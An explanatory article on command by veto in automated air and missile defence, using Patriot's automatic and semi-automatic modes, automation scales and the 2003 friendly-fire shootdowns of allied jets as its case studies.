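# Command by veto in autonomous weapons and missile defence

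## What it means to command by veto

Under command by veto, an automated weapon selects a target and fires at it unless a person forbids the shot in time. Armed forces use it mainly for defence against missiles, aircraft and drones, which can arrive too quickly for a crew to decide on each one. A well-documented example is Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system. It has an automatic mode that works this way and a semi-automatic mode in which an operator must authorise each engagement. Engineers, soldiers and lawyers have long argued about whether a person with only a few seconds to stop a shot meaningfully controls the weapon.

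Command by veto falls between command by approval and full autonomy. Under command by approval, which human factors researchers call management by consent, the machine can propose a shot but cannot fire until a person agrees. Under full autonomy, the machine fires on its own decision and nobody has a chance to intervene.

A veto differs from an approval in the system's default, meaning what it does when the operator does nothing. Suppose a radar detects an object flying towards an airfield, the software classifies it as a hostile missile, and the operator does not respond. A system that requires approval will not fire, but a system under veto will launch an interceptor, just as a fully autonomous weapon would. The operator may have the same screen, information and number of seconds in both cases.

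An operator may be silent because she agrees, is looking at another part of the screen, cannot decide, or has a console that has lost its link to the launcher. The weapon behaves the same way in each case, so whoever sets the default also chooses which mistake can follow when there is no human input. A weapon that needs approval to fire may let a missile through, while one that fires unless vetoed may shoot at a friendly jet or an airliner. Which default is more cautious depends on what is in the sky that day.

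### A scale of automation and its critics

The standard vocabulary for these arrangements comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated vehicles and manipulators, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-step scale from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) applied a later version of the scale to air defence in *The Human Side of Automation*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory. The steps that matter for a weapon are listed below, with added notes on what happens if the operator stays silent and the usual label for each step.

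| Step | What the computer does | If the person does nothing | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | No shot | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | No shot | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a restricted time to veto, then acts | It fires | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | It fires | On or out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | It fires | Out of the loop |

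Step 5 is command by approval and step 6 is command by veto. The labels in the last column come from the debate over autonomous weapons. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, gives the usual definitions. A person is in the loop if the weapon can apply force only with human authorisation. A person is on the loop if the weapon needs no authorisation but a supervisor can override it. A person is out of the loop if the weapon operates without human authorisation, supervision or intervention. The article's current example of a supervised weapon is Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor drone that destroys incoming Russian drones without a human approving each interception.

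The two vocabularies differ at step 7. A supervisor who learns of a launch afterwards cannot veto it, but may still be able to switch the weapon off before the next one. Many people would call that being on the loop, but it is not command by veto over the first shot, so "on the loop" is the looser term.

Human factors researchers call the work at these middle steps supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in when needed. Hawley and colleagues use Sheridan's distinction between sharing control, where the person and computer handle different parts of the job at once, and trading control, where one replaces or backs up the other. They describe a Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode as trading control to the computer. Trading control raises the questions of when to hand it over and when to take it back.

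A number on this scale predicts rather little about how well operators perform, according to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The paper re-examines a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects the people who use it. Most of the experiments were laboratory exercises, and only four used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four, whose participants included air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. In three of the five, the degree of automation had no relation to routine performance of the main task. In one, performance rose with automation, and in another it fell sharply. Five studies are few, and a small experiment may find no effect only because it is small. But the results give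 no support for using the scale to predict an operator's performance. Jamieson and Skraaning allow that it may still work for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours.

They also report that several airlines wrote fixed levels of automation into their cockpit policies and then dropped them, because pilots combine the features of an autopilot in ways that no single scale describes. Sheridan replied in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that he and Verplank never intended their scale as guidance for design.

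The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the scale for a different reason. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) he calls it "mind-limiting", because a single line from human to computer makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He would measure the two separately and aim for a high level of both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the argument and adds that a design can fail through too much automation and too little control, or the reverse. The point has some force for weapons, because Step 6 covers veto windows of both two seconds and ten minutes, and covers a display that shows only a blinking symbol as well as one that fully explains why the software classified the target as hostile. The scale usefully identifies the default, but it does not show whether the operator can make any use of the veto.

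### Vetoing an officer and vetoing a machine

People commanded other people by veto long before they commanded missiles that way. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes delegation in terms that could apply to a human or a machine subordinate. A subordinate with "approval" authority must submit a plan and wait, while one with "override" authority proceeds unless the supervisor intervenes. Miller suggests that the two might agree on a lag period during which the subordinate waits for an override, but warns that there is no guarantee the supervisor will intervene in time.

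Navies have relied on override authority for decades. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Maritime Operations* (2018, revised 2021) describes the American form, called command by negation. The officer in tactical command delegates functions such as air defence or anti-submarine warfare to subordinate commanders. They take "the required action without delay" and keep the officer informed, but the officer retains the authority to deny any particular action. The doctrine gives "command by veto" as the equivalent allied term. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article for the Australian Army's journal, also treats the terms as equivalent but has them the other way round, with "negation" as the allied usage.

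The Australian article traces command by veto to the Second World War and the decade after it. Until then, a captain could follow a battle from the bridge. Radar produced more information than anyone could put together there, so the US Navy moved that work to a separate operations room. Aircraft and guided weapons then left less time to respond. Because no captain could stay awake and fully informed around the clock, captains began to delegate decisions, usually about the use of weapons, to warfare officers who act in the captain's presence or on a shared radio circuit. The officer announces an intention and may assume approval unless the captain countermands it.

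People who cite the practice as a precedent for automated weapons tend to leave out its limits. It mostly covers defensive or routine actions, and the delegate is a trained and trusted officer who works from preplanned responses. The captain can grant full autonomy for one kind of action and partial autonomy for another, and can change both as the threat changes. The captain remains accountable throughout. Warfare officers are never given the decision to use strike weapons against targets ashore.

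The article extends the term to machines. On Australia's Hobart-class destroyers, which carry the American Aegis combat system, someone sets in advance the conditions under which the system will fire a missile or recommend firing one. If the system is set to fire, it does so when a threat meets those conditions, unless a human observer intervenes.

This resembles the older practice in form, but it lacks the human delegate. The article stresses that command by veto relies on a "shared tactical understanding" between captain and delegate. A warfare officer who sees something odd about a contact can hesitate, ask the captain, or decide that the planned response does not fit. When the captain stays silent, a person has already examined that particular target and judged it hostile, whereas perhaps nobody has done so when the operator of an automatic system stays silent. The people who chose the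 system's settings also exercised judgement, but they did so beforehand and about targets in general. Software does have the advantage that it does not tire and applies its rules consistently. But the naval record is evidence that a veto works over competent people, and it applies to software only to the extent that the software can recognise cases its settings do not fit.

### What happens in an engagement

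By the time an operator can veto a shot, the machine has already made several judgements. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that soldiers call "detect-to-engage" or the kill chain, and notes that the US military has fielded weapons that automate every function in it (CNAS, 2021). In air defence, the sequence runs roughly as follows.

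1. **Detect.** The radar transmits pulses and receives an echo from something in the sky.
2. **Track.** The computer joins successive echoes into a running record of one object's position, speed and heading. This record is called a track. It may be false, since clutter or interference can produce a track with no object behind it.
3. **Classify.** The software works out what kind of object the track represents, largely from how it moves. It might be an aircraft, a ballistic missile, a cruise missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions and so threatens the air defence radar itself.
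4. **Identify.** The system or its crew decides whose object it is.
5. **Assign.** A commander or a computer chooses which unit will fire, and how many missiles. Hawley and colleagues point out that anti-aircraft guns once filled the air with a "curtain of steel", whereas the cost of missiles led commanders to pick the most suitable unit to fire one or at most two at each threat.
6. **Launch.** The interceptor leaves its launcher.
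7. **Intercept.** The interceptor flies to a predicted meeting point, corrects its course on the way, and either explodes near the target or collides with it.

Crews rely heavily on a system called identification friend or foe (IFF) to identify objects on radar. A transmitter beside the radar sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with a code of its own. A valid answer marks the aircraft as a friend, but the lack of one does not confirm a foe. An enemy missile gives no answer, and neither does a friendly jet whose transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. A fault in the ground equipment has the same effect. Crews therefore combine IFF with other evidence, such as whether the object is keeping to an agreed flight corridor and whether anyone can reach the pilot by radio.

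A veto normally comes after a target is assigned and before launch, so the operator's decision may rest on earlier errors. If the software has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile, the screen will show a missile. Hawley and colleagues blame misclassified tracks for what they call an unacceptable number of fratricides (attacks on one's own side) during Patriot's otherwise successful use in the two Gulf wars. Command by approval has the same weakness, because an operator who must approve a launch may depend just as heavily on automated tracking and classification as one who can veto it.

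### Five choices in the design of a veto

Two weapons at step 6 can give their operators very different amounts of control. Five choices account for most of the variation.

The designer has to decide whether the alert goes to the console operator, the battery commander, a headquarters many kilometres away, or several of these at once. A headquarters often has more information, including flight plans and reports from other radars, but the console operator has the switch that stops the launch. The veto is weak if the person who knows that the track is a friendly aircraft must first reach someone else by radio to stop the launch.

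The veto window is the time between when an operator can first know of a planned engagement and the last moment anyone can stop it. It can open late, when the system announces that it is about to fire, or early, when the software first classifies the track as a threat. Opening it early gives the operator longer to check, but it also produces alerts about many tracks that the system would never have engaged.

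The window also has to close, and designers can choose how. They can set a fixed delay, like Miller's lag period. A working paper by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) describes another method. ICRAC favours prohibiting autonomous weapons but would consider a narrow exception for systems that defend inhabited vehicles and places against missiles and artillery. Where a human could react, it wants the system to wait for a human decision until "imperative safety reasons compel an automatic response". This keeps the window open as long as the threat allows, but a defender who waits for the last safe moment may have no time for a second shot if the first misses.

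Designers must decide what the system does when its operators are silent, and the default can differ by target. A crew could let the system fire by default at ballistic missiles, which carry no pilots, and hold fire by default against anything that might be an aircraft. ICRAC's proposal combines the two defaults, so that if the operators stay silent, the system waits until the last moment and then fires. Designers must also decide whether a broken communications link counts as silence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff value command by negation partly because subordinates can carry on when an enemy jams communications. A missile battery built on the same principle would become fully autonomous whenever its operator's console lost contact with the launcher.

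The last choice is whether anyone can undo the action. US air defence crews have two orders that differ on this point. "Cease fire" stops new launches but lets missiles already in flight continue to their targets. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight from intercepting, if technically possible, for instance by making them self-destruct. Where this is possible, the veto window extends into the interceptor's flight, though against a target at close range that may add only a few seconds.

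## How Patriot's automatic mode works

Patriot's crew set the default by selecting semi-automatic or automatic mode at their consoles, following their unit's standing procedures. Both modes use the same radar and software.

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual the Army cleared for public release in 1994, explains step by step how Patriot handles a track in each mode. It describes Patriot as a weapon against aircraft, because the first upgrades against ballistic missiles came a year later. The software has changed several times, but Patriot still has both modes.

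### Who can order or stop a shot

Patriot's basic fighting unit is the battery. Its crew sit in a truck-mounted shelter called the engagement control station, the only part of the battery with people in it during an air battle. From there they control a radar and up to eight launchers. The radar steers its beam electronically instead of rotating. It searches for and tracks targets, sends identification friend or foe (IFF) queries and guides the interceptors. Soldiers hand a launcher over to the station by turning a key on it to "remote", after which they have one minute to get at least 90 metres away. Eighteen countries now operate the system, according to *Patriot*, an overview by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

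Three people work in the station: a tactical control officer, an assistant and a communications operator. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes the officer and the assistant, who each have a console, as the two who supervise the automation directly. Under the U.S. Army manual of 1987, the operator at one console starts and monitors engagements, and the operator at the other makes sure that the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. On paper, then, the veto is a main duty of one crew member.

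A battalion normally has six batteries. It coordinates them from a similar shelter, the information and coordination central, which has no radar of its own. The tactical director there sees tracks from all the batteries and resolves conflicts when two batteries identify the same object differently. The battalion can also use this shelter to order a battery to engage a target or to restrict what the battery may fire at.

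A battery that loses contact with its battalion can fight alone. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), a later field manual, calls this operating autonomously, which is confusing in a debate about autonomous weapons. The battery is operating independently of its headquarters, not its crew. The crew are still at their consoles and can stop a shot, but they lose the battalion's information about whose aircraft are nearby.

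Permission to fire can come from higher still. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, writes in his memoir and critique *Patriot Wars* that Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force. After Patriot units shot down a British and an American jet in 2003, the Air Force took away their authority to fire even in self-defence, and similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote. The crew at the switch may therefore need permission from an officer far away, but Hawley adds that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask.

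### One track in semi-automatic mode

Suppose a fast aircraft is flying towards an airfield the battery defends. The radar detects it, the computer starts a track, and the battalion checks whether any other battery is tracking the same object.

The software then identifies the track by adding points for friendly signs and subtracting them for hostile ones. According to the U.S. Army manual, the score depends on where the object came from, whether it keeps to a safe-passage corridor, how fast it flies, whether it is jamming the radar, and how it answers IFF queries. Every few seconds the software converts the total into an identity, such as friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. A valid reply to Mode 4, the encrypted military query, overrides the score and makes the track a "true friend". An operator can change most of the other identities by hand.

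Next the software checks whether the rules in force allow a shot. Commanders set these rules, called weapons control statuses, for the battery's whole area or for blocks of airspace within it.

| Status | What automatic mode may engage |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing |
| Weapons tight | Tracks identified as hostile |
| Weapons free | Tracks identified as hostile or unknown |

If nobody selects a status, the system uses weapons tight. It never engages a track it has identified as a friend, whatever the status.

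If our aircraft qualifies, the software works out how urgent it is by subtracting the interceptor's flight time from the time the aircraft needs to reach the airfield. If the aircraft is 60 seconds away and the interceptor needs 25 seconds to meet it, a launch within the next 35 seconds would still protect the airfield. The software then adds the track to a ranked list called the to-be-engaged queue. It re-evaluates the queue once a second, based mainly on the importance of the site under threat and the time remaining.

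In semi-automatic mode, the queue is a recommendation. The display shows when an interception first becomes likely to succeed and when it will be too late to launch. An operator must select the track and press a switch marked "engage" before the software chooses a launcher, runs its final checks and fires.

This is command by approval, but Patriot has a separate setting for identification, which can also be automatic or manual. The 1987 manual favours automatic identification, even when a higher headquarters makes the final decision on identity, on the grounds that the software identifies tracks faster and more consistently than people do and leaves them free to study the special cases. A battery can therefore require a person to authorise every launch while the software alone determines which tracks are hostile.

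### The same track in automatic mode

Automatic mode changes nothing until the track reaches the queue. The number beside the target then becomes a countdown to launch.

Units can lengthen that countdown by setting an operator override time of 0 to 30 seconds, according to the U.S. Army manual. The system must keep a target on the displayed queue for at least that long before it fires. If only this delay is holding back the launch, a dash appears in front of the number. If the operators do nothing, the system fires when the countdown ends.

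The override time is a minimum, and the veto window can be much longer. An aircraft that the radar detects far away may be in the queue for some time before it comes within range, and the crew can study it while they wait. If an aircraft appears suddenly over a ridge, the crew may have only the override time, which the unit can set to zero. The system is also meant both to wait out the override time and to fire soon enough to save the airfield, and these requirements can conflict. If a unit has chosen 15 seconds and the aircraft appears with only 10 seconds left to fire, the system cannot do both. The manual lists the two requirements together without ranking them.

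The crew and their commanders can intervene at several points. The table combines the manual's account with Hawley's.

| When | What people can do | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Before the battle | Draw safe corridors and no-fire zones, list the sites to defend, choose identification criteria, set the override time | Every later track |
| After identification | Change the track's identity to friend | That track |
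| While it is on the queue | Put a hold or cease-fire on it | That track |
| Any time before launch | Select weapons hold or return to semi-automatic mode | All automatic launches by the battery in the area affected |
| Any time before launch | Put the launchers on standby | All launches from those launchers |
| After launch | Abort the missile | The missile in flight |

Just before launch, the software sends another IFF query. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the engagement, while a valid reply to one of the less secure queries puts the target on hold. If the IFF equipment is not working, the system skips this check and continues the engagement.

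The 1987 manual describes a switch that stops missiles after launch by shutting off the radar's transmissions. This destroys every missile the battery has in flight and makes the battery lose every track it holds. A crew who used it to save one aircraft during a raid would be unable to see any other targets until the radar found them again. That procedure was for an interceptor that relied on the ground radar for guidance all the way to its target. The newer PAC-3 missile has its own seeker for the final approach, so the switch may no longer work the same way. Hawley writes that the current system can abort a missile in flight, but gives no procedure or time limit for doing so.

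### Few ways to steer the logic

Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". The crew can let the software conduct engagements or stop it, but they have few of what he calls decision leverage points, where operators can influence the engagement logic while it is running.

The manual partly supports him. During a battle, a crew can switch between the sets of identification points that the Army supplied for peacetime, heightened alert and war, but it cannot change the value of any single item. If the operators learn that a damaged friendly jet is coming home outside its corridor with a dead transponder, they can mark its track as a friend, provided they can tell which track it is. They cannot make the software require stronger evidence for the next ten minutes before it classifies fast aircraft from that direction as hostile. The closest they can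 come is to stop automatic fire in that whole block of sky.

The 1987 design let crews stop the engagement of a single track and leave the rest running, so "all-or-none" is an overstatement if it suggests that an operator must shut everything down to save one aircraft. But crews had no way to correct the logic that had put the track on the queue. They had to catch each mistake separately, and a flaw in the criteria could produce the same mistake again a minute later.

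After the first loss of 2003, commanders tried to make up for this by keeping the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before any shot. Unlike the "engage" switch, this improvised form of command by approval did not tie the approval to a target. Once a launcher returned to ready, the system could fire it at any track that already qualified, even one that the person giving the order did not have in mind.

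### Software from the edge of space

Hawley traces the problem to the software's origins. He once asked a systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the automatic mode's engagement logic came from, and the engineer replied that the company had adapted it from Safeguard. This was the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. The evidence for this is one conversation that Hawley recalls, though he worked on studies of Patriot during its development and was well placed to hear of it.

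Safeguard was nearly autonomous once its operators had permission to begin. Hawley considers this reasonable for a weapon meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, because the defenders would accept great risks and there was little else up there to hit. Patriot works much lower down, among friendly and enemy jets, drones and clutter. According to Hawley, its developers included the automatic mode because it was available and they could imagine Cold War battles in which it would be useful. The Army did not fully grasp how much more often the software would encounter ambiguous objects at lower altitudes.

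He describes the software as brittle, meaning it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Brittleness matters less against ballistic missiles, because they have no pilot and, after burning their fuel early, follow a path that a computer can predict. If the software fires at one that would have landed in the desert, the battery has wasted an interceptor.

Aircraft are harder to classify. They turn, climb and change speed, and friendly and hostile ones may do so in much the same way. Their pilots also break rules for good reasons. A program that adds up points counts each of the damaged jet's departures from the plan against it, because the program has no information about the damage. A person who has heard the pilot on the radio can see that the damage explains all of them. Hawley's early studies therefore concluded that automatic mode did not suit conventional air threats.

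He accepts that ballistic missile engagements require more automation than semi-automatic mode provides, because they are too complex and too short for a person to direct each step. This suggests using different defaults for different targets, and by 2003 Patriot batteries could run in an automatic mode specific to ballistic missiles. But separate defaults protect a pilot only if the software can tell an aircraft from a missile, and they do not help if a false missile track appears near a real aircraft.

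### From caution to trust

Sources conflict on whether the Army first told crews to use automatic mode. Hawley writes that when Patriot entered service in 1984, the guidance was not to use it. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual calls it the "preferred" mode because of the expected intensity of future conflicts. The guidance may have changed, or different parts of the Army may have disagreed. Hawley also remembers a school of thought that favoured automatic mode from the start.

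An official manual endorsed the automatic mode before Patriot could engage ballistic missiles, because the system might face large numbers of aircraft, the kind of target for which Hawley thought the software too brittle. The manual's date matters because Hawley's story can be read as one in which experience against missiles in 1991 won over a cautious Army.

The Army began upgrading Patriot in 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles. Crews first used the automatic mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in that war, though Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in which the system misclassified or misidentified a track.

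Hawley declines to judge whether the interceptors destroyed many Scuds. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quotes the physicist Theodore Postol's view that the interception rate was "possibly even 0%". If Postol was right, the war showed that automatic mode could launch interceptors in time, but showed little about whether the launches did any good. Even a high success rate against Scuds would not have shown how the mode behaved towards aircraft.

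The Army still came home confident in the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the fault, and training and battle procedures did not include warnings about it. In 1992 Hawley described the dangers in the first, unpublished version of *The Human Side of Automation*, but it had no effect. The Army then cut crews' experience and training while relying more on automatic mode, which needed expert supervision.

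### Later changes and what remains secret

After the losses of 2003 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended moving Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach. The Army's most ambitious response was to test a new fire coordination centre in the battalion command post, which Hawley compares to the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser. This would move the decision to fire from the van, where two people had been conducting engagements, to a place with a fuller picture of the airspace. The test had to show that the centre could make more accurate decisions quickly enough.

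In 2019 Drzymala and colleagues still described the officer and assistant in the engagement control station as the people who directly supervise the automation, and said the battalion post had only a limited ability to affect a battery remotely. They asked Patriot soldiers, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works, including how an operator's own actions affect it, ranked highest, averaging 6.9 out of 8. Accepting the system's recommendations without critical thought averaged only 3.0. These rankings are the opinions of fewer than 30 people, not measurements of error, but the top answer makes sense because the engagement mode, identification mode, control status and launcher setting together determine whether Patriot fires if the operator does nothing.

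The same paper discusses the future Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense system, which joins Patriot to other sensors and missiles in one network under the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). Combining sensors could give operators earlier warning and better evidence about a doubtful track, making their veto more useful. It could also leave them supervising a shot based on data from a distant radar that they do not run and whose faults they do not know.

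Much of the information an outsider would need to judge the veto is secret. The U.S. Army manual puts the identification point values and the system's performance data in a classified companion volume. Hawley notes that the reports of the Army's boards of inquiry into the 2003 losses and the full Defense Science Board report are also classified.

The lengths of veto windows are not public either. The range of 0 to 30 seconds comes from the 1987 software and does not show what units chose then or choose now. Hawley gives a decision time of less than 10 seconds for one of the 2003 engagements. Bertuccelli roughly divides an engagement into 20 seconds for the launch warning to arrive, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. The slides attribute these figures to an Army air defence command but include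 no measurements, and the figures cover the whole sequence up to launch, not just the part in which an operator could still veto it.

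## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 with about 60 Patriot fire units, up to 40 of them American and 22 from four other countries. They were assigned to stop short-range ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) notes in *Patriot System Performance* that they had no air defence role, although they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. Iraq flew no aircraft during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, so any jet a Patriot radar picked up was almost certainly friendly. Within two weeks Patriot crews had shot down two allied jets, and the pilot of a third had fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking him.

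The Pentagon had been warned about Patriot friendly fire before the 2003 shootdowns. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a 1996 Pentagon report of "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s. It also describes friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, in which Patriot crews used simulated missiles. In one exercise, the crews would have destroyed a whole formation of four F-16s.

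### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado GR4 that was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The missile struck at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams. Some accounts give the date as 22 March, which it still was in Greenwich. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) is the fullest public account and summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry.

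The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The software recognises such missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and a fast jet descending to land could meet them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

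The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used both the encrypted Mode 4 and an unencrypted code called Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during its mission. It concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.

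Some accounts have suggested that the aircrew may have been at fault. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, leaves open the possibility that they switched the IFF off over Iraq and forgot to turn it back on, but the Board had ruled that out. Scharre also writes that the battery could not have seen the Tornado's signal even if the aircraft had been sending one. This can be true only of Mode 1, because the Board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot.

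The battery also had no data link to its battalion because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a voice relay through a neighbouring battery. Scharre adds that the decision fell to a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training, whose unit was using older equipment than it had trained on. After a grenade attack at a nearby base that night, most of the soldiers around her went to guard the perimeter, leaving her in the control station with two enlisted soldiers. She asked other Patriot units by radio whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars may have been in the wrong place to see it.

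The Board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. A Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database gives a similar figure and places the Tornado about 16 miles away. McCarthy (2013) argues in an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, that the voice relay was too slow for battalion headquarters to establish in that time that the track was harmless.

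The crew could still have waited, and the Board found that the software would probably then have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But their training had reinforced the Army's habit of firing early and trusting the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Waiting also looks like the most dangerous choice when the screen shows a missile heading for your own radar. A minute is a long time in missile defence, but this crew could learn almost nothing new during it except by holding fire.

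### Did a person fire at the Tornado?

Sources disagree about whether the battery was in automatic mode. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* states that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time and fired unless a human overrode them. That would make the Tornado shootdown a case of command by veto.

The Ministry of Defence describes something closer to command by approval. It says the crew had about a minute to decide "whether to engage" and then "launched the missile". Scharre also writes that the lieutenant decided to fire, and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the crew as acting on the system's recommendation.

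The Defense Science Board's public summary calls Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic", but that describes the war as a whole, and the summary doesn't give the mode for this shot. The word "autonomous" has probably added to the confusion. The RAF Board lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was cut off from its battalion. FlightGlobal (2004) then reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", which a reader could easily take to mean automatic fire.

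However, the Army's response to the shootdown suggests that some Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, though not necessarily this one. According to Scharre, the Army ordered Patriot units to use manual (semi-automatic) mode against anti-radiation missiles. That order would have had little point if every battery had already been doing so.

The RAF Board's account deserves the most weight, because the Board had witness statements from American as well as British personnel. Based on that account, a person probably fired the missile, though no public document records the switch setting. If so, a person wrongly approved the shot, and the aircraft was lost even though the default was to hold fire.

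### The F-16, 24 or 25 March

Soon afterwards, the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 flying about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf received a warning that a radar was targeting him. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. He fired an anti-radiation missile, which knocked out the radar but injured nobody. The Associated Press (2003) and the Los Angeles Times date the incident to 24 March, while CBS News gives 25 March.

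Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the system on automatic to take cover, and that the radar had misidentified the F-16 as hostile. If so, the crew formally had a veto but nobody was at the console to use it, and the battery was in effect fully autonomous while they were away. The article names no source for its account. CBS News interviewed Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery when the missile hit, and its report does not mention an empty control station.

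It is also unclear whether the battery was about to fire. The Los Angeles Times describes the radar lock as preparation for a launch. But Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes another F-16 pilot complaining that Patriot crews were "locking us up on a regular basis". If so, most of these locks ended without a shot. Nobody has published how long the crew would have had to stop a launch. The Air Force maintained that the pilot did not know the radar was American, so he had no reason to hold fire.

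Government Executive also describes a briefing by the Army's lessons-learned centre that covered two of the Patriot incidents. The centre rated electronic identification as unreliable and found that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at keeping track of aircraft. It also urged that "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", which the magazine took as advice against automatic mode. Given how the Army uses "autonomous", the warning may have been about batteries cut off from their battalions, like the one that shot down the Tornado.

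### The Navy jet, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders adopted a standby setting for launchers as a second check, but it gave uneven protection. To fire at an anti-radiation missile, a crew now had to return a launcher to ready and then approve the engagement. Batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the crew only had to return a launcher to ready.

Commanders may have thought automatic mode was safe against ballistic missiles because their arcing flight is hard to confuse with an aircraft's. But since before the invasion, Patriot screens in Kuwait had been showing ballistic missiles that did not exist, and had sometimes displayed friendly aircraft as missiles. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes soldiers in a command post staring at the symbol for an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted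 "Don't shoot!" He had no console, but he had the right information, and his warning stopped the soldiers, who told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war, according to an Army report that Riggs cites, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Scharre calls the radar interference behind such tracks "novel and unexpected", which may have been true when the units arrived, but by April this battalion had been reporting false missiles to its superiors for weeks.

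Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after a bombing raid near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and decided that it was itself the target. Each report made the others seem more credible, and all three crews grew "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

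The tactical director at the battalion then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the track already qualified as a target, so the system fired from the first launcher that became available. It launched two interceptors. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

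The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make the shot deliberate. However, according to Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". That wording fits Hawley's account better.

The crew had only seconds. Pressing one tab would have shown them the target's speed, and so whether it moved like a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs reports that the interceptors had launched before anyone could check. White saw the interceptors coming, radioed his lead pilot and turned. His father told CBS News that it was probably all over within four seconds. The screens in the control station showed the target as a destroyed ballistic missile, and the soldiers were euphoric.

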